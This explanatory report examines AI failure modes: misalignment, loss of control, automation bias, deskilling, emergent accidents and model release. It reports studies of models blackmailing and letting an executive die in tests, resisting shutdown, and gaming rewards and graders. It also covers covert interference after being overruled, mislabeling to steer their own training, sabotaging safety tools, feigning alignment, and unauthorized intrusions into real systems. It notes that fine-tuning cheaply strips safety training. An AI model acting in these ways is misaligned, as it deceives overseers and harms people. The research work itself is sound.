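Systems without AI can also fail in conditions their designers did not expect. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which struck an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, attributes the failure to an error in the tracking calculation that grew the longer the system ran.

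After the radar detected a missile, the Patriot's computer predicted where it would appear next and examined only that part of the radar beam, the "range gate". As GAO explains, the prediction depended on the missile's velocity and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary arithmetic, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

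3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 seconds ≈ 0.343 seconds

A ballistic missile travels a long way in a third of a second. According to BTW Media, the error displaced the range gate by about 687 meters, so the system searched an empty part of the sky. The same calculation gives a displacement of only about 55 meters after eight hours.

The Patriot battery had been running continuously for more than 100 hours. GAO found that the Patriot had never before defended against a Scud and that nobody had expected it to run for so long. In the primer's terms, this was a failure of robustness, because the system had the right objective but carried it out badly. Engineers who knew about the error could calculate all of it with one multiplication, and restarting the clock would have removed it.

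### Two ways to learn the wrong objective

The CNAS paper describes two ways in which a system can come to pursue something other than what its developers wanted. One is specification gaming, in which the developers reward the wrong thing. Researchers once trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by rewarding it when human evaluators, watching through a camera, judged that it had succeeded. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Similarly, ChatGPT flattered users in April 2025 because its training had rewarded short-term approval.

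CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary by Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan, gives another example, in which an AI model told to prevent sorting errors in a list deleted the list. Such cheating is now also common in serious work. Scanlon and Egan report that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, found cheating in at least one in six successful completions of its hardest tasks. The British government's AI Security Institute found that every leading model it tested cheated or tried to.

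In goal misgeneralization, a system learns the wrong goal, which can happen even when the reward is exactly right. Researchers trained an agent to cross an obstacle course and collect a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand end. "Go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward on every training level, so nothing in the training favored the intended goal.

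The agent still got past the obstacles competently, which separates this case from an ordinary failure of robustness. A system that breaks down in new conditions is often easy to notice and does little, but one that keeps its skills while losing the intended goal can do a great deal. The distinction is not sharp, though. Højmark and colleagues use both the coin and the hospital X-rays as examples of right outputs for wrong reasons, and the main difference may be that a classifier only labels images while an agent acts.

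The two mechanisms need different remedies. Putting the coin in different places during training would probably have taught the agent to look for it. Training the robot arm on more varied objects would not have helped, because blocking the camera's view would have earned the reward with any object. The evaluators needed a second camera or some other way to reward the grasp itself.

### From misalignment to loss of control

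The developers of the robot arm and the coin agent noticed the problem and could change the training, so neither case was a loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses that term for a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorized constraints that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted results.

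The usual argument for how a system might escape human control starts from the observation that almost any objective is harder to achieve after someone has switched the system off or changed what it pursues. A sufficiently capable system with the wrong objective may therefore resist correction even if nobody trained it to. Resources and influence will also be useful to it, because they help with almost any objective. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, models received a request to shut down partway through a series of math problems. Some prevented the shutdown, even when explicitly instructed to allow it.

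Specification gaming can also lead to loss of control. A system that has learned to pursue a score would gain more from controlling the scoring than from any single success, and if it took over the scoring, further training could no longer correct it. Goal misgeneralization is dangerous because the wrong goal may not show until the system is in use, when people already depend on it and have given it access to networks, money or weapons.

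Two abilities could make a technical failure hard or impossible to undo, according to CNAS. One is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to outside computers and runs there independently, leaving its operators without most of their means of changing or stopping it. According to the working paper, this was not a pressing concern as recently as 2025, because models lacked the skill to do it against reasonable security. The other is the ability to do AI research. Models already write training code, generate training data and help evaluate their successors, so a misaligned model could pass its faults on to later, more capable ones.

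Four months after that paper, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. No person directed the intrusion. According to CNAS, the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. This was specification gaming by models skilled enough to affect another company. The damage was limited to some internal datasets and service credentials, which Hugging Face revoked. The incident doesn't meet the Institute for Security and Technology's definition because nobody lost the power to stop the models, but OpenAI apparently didn't know about the intrusion until Hugging Face described it publicly roughly a week later.

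### How misalignment differs from unreliability

In the CNAS working paper, Withers, Kim and Chiu give three reasons for treating misalignment as more than another kind of unreliability. One is that greater capability can make misalignment more harmful. Better vision will help a targeting system that misses its targets because it sees poorly, but if the system has learned to aim at the wrong things, better vision will help it hit more of them.

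Their second reason is that tests can miss misalignment. The wrong objective may produce the right behavior under every condition the testers try, just as "go right" worked while the coin stayed in the same place. Their third reason is that the errors compound. An unreliable logistics program wastes fuel here and there and may correct itself, but a misaligned one keeps erring in the same direction and may work against people's attempts to correct it.

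The Patriot failure at Dhahran, which the paper uses as an example of unreliability, also fits the second and third descriptions. The timing error was invisible in a short test, and it grew the longer the system ran. Hidden and compounding errors are therefore not unique to misalignment. The argument about capability holds up better, since nothing suggests that a faster computer or a sharper radar would have made the Patriot more dangerous to the troops it protected. Part of the argument about compounding also holds up better, because the timing error did not prevent anyone from restarting the system.

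The paper acknowledges that the robot arm had no concept of deception. Large language models, however, have learned from vast amounts of human writing about goals, strategy and deception, and can in principle behave in ways that hide a wrong objective from the people checking for it.

More capable models have not always been more misaligned in practice. The paper cites OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which improved on their predecessors but conspicuously gamed their rewards. Both companies then released still more capable models that misbehaved less. Developers can evidently reduce misalignment while capabilities grow, at least as far as their tests can detect it.

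### The blackmail tests and their critics

In June 2025, Anthropic published the most widely reported experiments on misalignment in language models. It tested 16 leading models from several developers as agents in simulated companies, where they could read and send company email. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals*, describes the central scenario. The model learned from the emails that the simulated company was about to replace it, and that the executive or engineer responsible was having an affair. It could accept replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

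| Model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

In a more extreme version, a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Most of the models did so in at least some runs when they faced replacement and their assigned goal conflicted with the executive's plans.

Anthropic's researchers said that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces offer many other options. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Other critics objected that the stories were full of implausibly convenient clues. A rate of 96 percent in such a test is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in a real office. It does show that the models' safety training had not ruled the behavior out. CNAS goes little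 further, arguing that failure in an artificial setting still limits the assurance developers can give about ordinary settings.

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, made a broader complaint in July 2025 about research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They compared it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee named Washoe signing "water bird" at the sight of a swan. Then Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded and counted every sign made by another chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it, and that much of the signing looked like a way of getting food. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in the AI research, such as relying on striking transcripts, using few control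 conditions, and describing models in terms of what they want or intend. They called for better experiments because they took the danger seriously.

Some later work answers them better than the blackmail tests did. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran newer models through new scenarios, 20 times per model. In one, an AI agent at a fictional laboratory had objected to an experiment, and its managers had overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of its 20 runs. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 combined runs. Several often interfered without permission but told their managers. The researchers warn against ranking models by these figures, because they had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and had developed this one partly on Gemini 3.1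 Pro.

In the most informative experiment, which had a proper control, a model judged whether another AI system had followed its operator's instructions. The system had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the right label was always "non-compliant". The experiment varied a sentence about how the judging model's developer, such as Anthropic, would use the labels. When the sentence implied that the correct label would train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. When it implied instead that examples labelled "compliant" would be used to discourage compliance, and so encourage refusal, the rate fell to 16.7 percent. Without any such sentence, it was 27.8 percent. Reversing the consequence cut Claude Opus 4.8's rate from 74.4 to 3.3 percent.

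Each figure comes from 90 judgments of the same 18 transcripts, so the stated consequence of the label, not differences between the transcripts, explains the change. Models from other companies showed much less of this effect, with error rates between about 1 and 14 percent under the first wording, but the researchers had picked the kind of refusals that Claude models tend to defend. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7 percent, mostly because the model declined to give a label.

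Lynch and colleagues also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios. This is stronger evidence of progress on blackmail than on misalignment in general, because a search for new scenarios readily turned up new failures.

### Models that recognize a test

A behavioral test is useful only if the system would behave the same way outside it. In some misalignment tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated in over 80 percent of runs that it might be being tested, compared with below 10 percent for its predecessor, Sonnet 4. CNAS recounts that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of the network associated with recognizing tests. Some of its good behavior in testing seems to have depended on recognizing the test.

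A contrived story may also lead a model to play the villain, making the test exaggerate the danger. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference far too small to show whether suspecting a test made it behave better or worse.

A third possibility is that a model pursues its task recklessly and dismisses evidence that would count against continuing. Anthropic found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first reported that the models attacked real targets because they believed everything was a simulation. After a longer investigation, it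 withdrew that explanation as too trusting of what the models had written. It now attributes the incidents to this kind of biased reasoning and recklessness.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The investigators later reran parts of that episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The models never pursued goals beyond the exercise, and a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. But Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this serious.

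Anthropic then built a simulated version of such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 percent. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

### What training on rewards teaches

Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as programming problems and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. A grader, usually an automated one, assigns the score. If the grader has loopholes, training will also teach the model to exploit them. Two sets of experiments have examined what else a model learns in the process.

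The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a study Anthropic published in November 2025. Researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with imaginary criminals, reason about harmful goals, and feign agreement with safety rules, none of which the researchers had trained it to do. When they asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a deliberately weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

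Standard safety training helped only partly. Afterward the model behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming work, so anyone who tested it only by chatting would have missed the problem. When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehavior largely disappeared. Strict prohibitions made that misbehavior worse. The proposed explanation is that a model learns something general about breaking rules only when its cheating is against the rules.

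If that is right, specification gaming can lead to goal misgeneralization. The model learns a narrow trick from a flaw in the reward, then generalizes to something much broader. The researchers had made cheating unusually easy for the model to discover, so the result does not show how often this happens in ordinary training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the AI Security Institute, partly reproduced the effect with training tasks other than Anthropic's.

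In a July 2026 study, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. This is hard to measure because a model that tries to please its grader and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what the model had learned about the grader.

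They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader favored one style of programming and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, favored the opposite style. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way around. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared how often each used the style in question:

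Gap = rate when the grader favors the style − rate when the grader opposes it

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader against the other party. The researchers had to set the two against each other because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it.

To check the method, they trained one model to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The average gap it measured also rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to game its rewards.

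The researchers then applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader on average. Another test concerned honesty instead of programming style. The model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could not finish the task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

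| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader favored finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader favored honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Whether the late version kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. This is the best evidence so far for the CNAS paper's claim about capability, since the training meant to make o3 more capable also made it more responsive to the grader. It also supports the claim about tests, because a developer whose grader rewarded honesty would have seen the late version keep its promise 91 percent of the time and might well have considered it the more honest version.

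The saved versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that the public used. Most of the tasks were programming, where pressure from graders is strongest, and Højmark and colleagues found the upward trend on only some tasks. They also cannot rule out that something in the invented documents favored one party for unrelated reasons. The design still avoids most of what Summerfield and colleagues had criticized. It has a control condition and a check against known cases, and it defines reward-seeking by what changes a model's behavior rather than by what the model writes about its motives.

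### Alignment as one entry among six

The primer's table of six issues gives alignment the same standing as calibration. This helps with its original purpose, because an official buying an AI system can ask the seller about each issue. There was also much less evidence in 2024 that misalignment deserved special treatment.

The table's entries are of different kinds. Poor robustness and poor calibration are defects, an adversarial attack is an opponent's action, and opacity is an obstacle to inspection. Misalignment is a possible cause of loss of control, which is an outcome. Drexel and Withers say that issues will be most dangerous in combination, so their scheme leaves room for links between entries, but the table does not show them.

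The table also cannot show that progress on one entry may make another more dangerous. A targeting system that has learned the wrong objective will pursue that objective more effectively if engineers make the system robust to bad weather and teach it to judge its own confidence accurately. An official who saw improvement in both rows would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the system had become safer.

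Misalignment also weakens the evidence about the other issues. Engineers measure robustness and calibration by testing a system and assuming that it will behave the same way in use. That assumption is reasonable for an image classifier if the test images resemble the real ones, but much less so for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test or has learned to give graders what they reward. Such a model might score well on the other rows only because of how it was tested. Officials therefore need to know first whether the system has the right objective, because the answer determines how much they can trust the rest of the table.

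## Integration into complex systems

An AI tool can have the right objective, pass its tests and still cause an accident once it becomes part of a hospital, a market or an air-defense battery. The primer's third dimension covers such cases. Five of its eight issues concern the people who work with the tool. The others are tight coupling and emergent behavior, which are properties of the larger system, and release and proliferation, which affect how many systems a model ends up in and who controls it there.

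### Automation bias and misplaced trust

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not raise an alarm. Algorithm aversion has the opposite effect, leading people to reject advice that is better than their own judgment.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how both tendencies vary with knowledge of AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones in partly obscured pictures, allowing seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. They randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its advice was right.

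Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. But these rates measure reliance, not bias, because switching to a correct answer is sensible.

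A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), counted the errors directly. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the trials with AI advice and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These figures include trials in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the civilians about 18 percent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

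Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap, but they cannot prove it, because the two surveys were three years apart and ChatGPT came into wide use between them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's errors.

The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as when it was described as still in training (4.6 percent). The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues count this in the cadets' favor, since operators should trust a system in proportion to its record. But the researchers had randomized the advice, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other. The cadets were relying on a description, which in a real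 purchase may come from the seller.

Too little trust in automation can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

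At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an enemy missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

Early on March 23, 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it descended toward a Patriot battery, the battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew had little contact with anyone who might have known about the aircraft. The battery crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

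The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The US Army had also trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the computer would have reclassified it.

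Paul Scharre describes the other accident, on April 2, in his book *Army of None* (2018). A Patriot unit's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, to keep the option of firing. But the crew had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. Its missiles hit an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as cascades of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and went further because the organization normally used the automatic settings.

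Trusting the Patriot's computer was dangerous because most of its alarms could be false even if it rarely misclassified an aircraft. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights. The Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken just one flight in a thousand for a missile, it would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. That means 82 percent of its alarms would have been wrong, even though it classified 99.9 percent of flights correctly. A crew that knew only its accuracy would have had no reason to doubt an alarm.

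The usual remedy is to keep a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve the machine's action. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that this gives a false sense of security. Sometimes the person makes things worse. For example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The crew that shot down the Tornado had full authority to hold fire but lacked independent evidence, since nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the machine they were supposed to check.

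### When people have to take over

Automation can also leave people less able to do the job themselves. The usual evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A program that combines several readings into a diagnosis is less automated than one that also chooses the response. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the degrees of automation and people's performance under them, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (exactly opposite) to +1 (identical).

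More automation was associated with better performance while the automation worked (an average correlation of +0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared programs that analyze information with programs that choose an action, with correlations of +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. Making the choice themselves may keep people familiar enough with the situation to take over. However, at least half of the six experiments did not measure performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data.

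Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the findings may not apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. One of those four measured air traffic controllers' performance after a breakdown, and the degree of automation made no detectable difference. Jamieson and Skraaning also report their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation left the operators' routine performance unchanged and improved their awareness of what the plant was doing.

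Their objection weakens the case that the lumberjack effect is a general law. It offers less reassurance about nuclear plants, because they report no result for operators who had to take over after a failure, which is when the effect is supposed to appear. The evidence on the effect is good for simple tasks and inexperienced people but nearly absent for professionals.

Eroded sensitivity to operations means losing track of what a system is doing from moment to moment. The meta-analysis found that this kind of awareness declined modestly as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29, although two of the 11 experiments that measured it found the opposite. *Losing the Loop*, from the National Defense University's INSS, describes how the same thing could happen to commanders. As AI filters and ranks more of the information, the commander shifts from making decisions to supervising,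 with less time to reflect, and still gives the order but only after software has narrowed the options.

### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

Deskilling is a slower loss of ability, caused by lack of practice. The primer lists it with enfeeblement, a dependence so general that people can no longer manage without the technology. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious growths on the screen.

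Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate for adenomas, the most common precancerous growths, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

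A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

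| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish result may have causes other than deskilling. The before and after groups of patients differed in sex and in how many were sedated, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London gave a similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). But a separate study that Zhou cites found that doctors' eyes traveled less over the screen when the AI was on, which could plausibly weaken their habit of searching.

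The Norwegian trial is better designed, because each doctor went through all three phases, but it does not rule out deskilling. For the experienced doctors, the data fit anything from a slight improvement to a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors clearly found more with AI. Adjusted for patient differences, their results were no better afterward than at the start, so they had learned little from using the tool.

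Neither study is a reason to give up AI in screening. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. But if a hospital employs fewer readers because the AI is reliable and saves work, it will have fewer people to fall back on when the AI fails.

### The flash crash of 2010

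In all these cases somebody could, at least in principle, have noticed the error and stepped in. On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the American markets moved too fast for that. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of leading shares, fell about 600 points in five minutes and regained most of the loss within the next twenty. The two main market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, jointly investigated and reconstructed what had happened.

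At 2:32 p.m., on a day when prices were already falling, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts' value followed the S&P 500 share index, so selling them protected the company against a further fall. The program aimed to account for 9 percent of trading, measured over the previous minute, whatever the price:

Contracts to sell per minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute

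This rule treats heavy trading as a sign that there are plenty of buyers. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second and are designed to hold little at any time. These firms bought many of the contracts and soon began to resell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

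The trading firms were passing the same contracts around, but the selling program counted each trade as new volume. If these repeated trades raise volume from 50,000 to 100,000 contracts a minute, the program's sales rise from 4,500 to 9,000, even though there are no new buyers. The company sold all its contracts in about 20 minutes. The one earlier time it had sold that many in a day, it took more than five hours.

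At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and the price of the contracts then began to recover. But the fall had already spread to individual shares, because other programs trade on any gap between the index and the shares that make it up. Many firms had set their programs to pause when prices moved unusually far. This was sensible for each firm, but so many paused at once that hardly any buyers remained, and some shares sold for a penny while others sold for $100,000.

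The firms were tightly coupled through shared prices, so one program's sale almost instantly became a signal to another. The crash was emergent, because no firm had written a program to crash the market and testing any single program would have revealed nothing alarming. Deliberate deception may also have contributed. Navinder Sarao, a London trader, later pleaded guilty to misleading others with orders he meant to cancel, though researchers dispute how much his trading affected the market that day.

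The crash was far from a catastrophe on the primer's scale, and it did not require anything like modern AI. A five-second pause in trading ended the fall in the futures market. The pause gave people hardly any time to think, but it broke the feedback loop between trading volume and selling.

### Teams of AI agents

Language models now make emergent behavior possible in ordinary office work, because companies can assign a job to a team of AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared such teams with single agents running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000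 per patient.

Nobody could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treating even 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost $1,445 per patient on average. Within the $1,000 limit, the program could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half the cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents put first.

A single agent did the whole job, while in the team a project-manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a different coding agent. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught a share of the sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Greater capability did not always widen the gap, since Mythos Preview had the smallest of the five models on another task.

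Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists first studied in bystanders who fail to help because others are present. A coding agent that works only on its own part may never run the finished program on patient records, and so never discover that the program misses sepsis. An agent that does discover the problem may ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Developers usually want an agent to keep to its assignment, so this problem differs from a model learning the wrong objective.

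The researchers let the agents talk in a group chat and had them review one another's work, sometimes with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, but neither remedy worked reliably. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and one coding agent was responsible for meeting them and had the authority to change any file.

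The researchers tested only Anthropic's models, and they chose the sepsis task because earlier work had already found a gap there. They also treat the single agent's choice as the right one, although a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree. These limitations don't affect the practical warning that a safety test of one agent does not predict how a team of the same agents will behave.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

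In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory, which holds that careful management cannot make some systems safe. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A control-room light suggested that the valve was closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling. Each fault was small, but together they produced a situation that nobody in the control room understood.

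Perrow classified systems by how their parts interact and how tightly they are coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that operators neither expect nor see. In a tightly coupled system, operators have no time to stop and think.

| | Loosely coupled | Tightly coupled |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple interactions** | Assembly lines | Dams |
| **Complex interactions** | Universities | Nuclear plants |

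Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents as a normal result of how they work. Complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central procedures, and no organization can fully provide both. Extra safety devices may not help, because each adds new interactions. AI could make a system more complex by making it harder to understand, and more tightly coupled by making it faster.

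A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, reached a more hopeful conclusion by studying organizations that had few accidents where many would be expected. They found that on aircraft carriers, authority moved to whoever knew most about the problem at hand, and even junior sailors could stop a landing if they saw something wrong. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later listed "sensitivity to operations" among the defining habits of these high-reliability organizations, and the primer's "eroded sensitivity" uses their term. If AI makes people less attentive to their work, it weakens one of the main habits that have kept organizations safe when their work is dangerous.

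*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) challenges Perrow from another direction. It argues that people knew beforehand about the hazards behind disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, but did not act on them for organizational, political and economic reasons. It calls the idea that these disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions a misconception.

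The Patriot's weaknesses were known before they led to failures in combat. Two weeks before a Scud struck Dhahran, the Army received Israeli data showing that the system's tracking drifted the longer it ran. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The Defense Science Board noted that the system's weakness in identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in many training exercises before 2003, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

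Perrow's defenders can reply that every large organization has a long list of known hazards, and that the one that mattered is clear only in hindsight. That is a fair point about Three Mile Island but a weaker one about Dhahran, where the Army had diagnosed the fault and was already shipping the fix. Calling accidents inevitable is also less useful than it sounds. A system with a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year has a 33 percent chance of at least one in 40 years. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent, the figure drops to 4 percent. An accident is eventually certain in both cases, but the reduction is well worth the effort. Perrow's theory is a reason for designers to build in pauses like the one in Chicago, and the argument by Kroll and colleagues is a reason for managers to act on the warnings they already have.

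### Release, theft and shared models

Once a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) are released for anyone to download, the developer can no longer watch how people use the model, refuse a customer or recall a faulty version. Each hospital, bank or army that copies the model must install any correction itself, and the developer may not know which organizations have copies.

Users can also remove the safeguards. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish trained Meta's open model to stop refusing harmful requests, using one graphics processor and less than $200.

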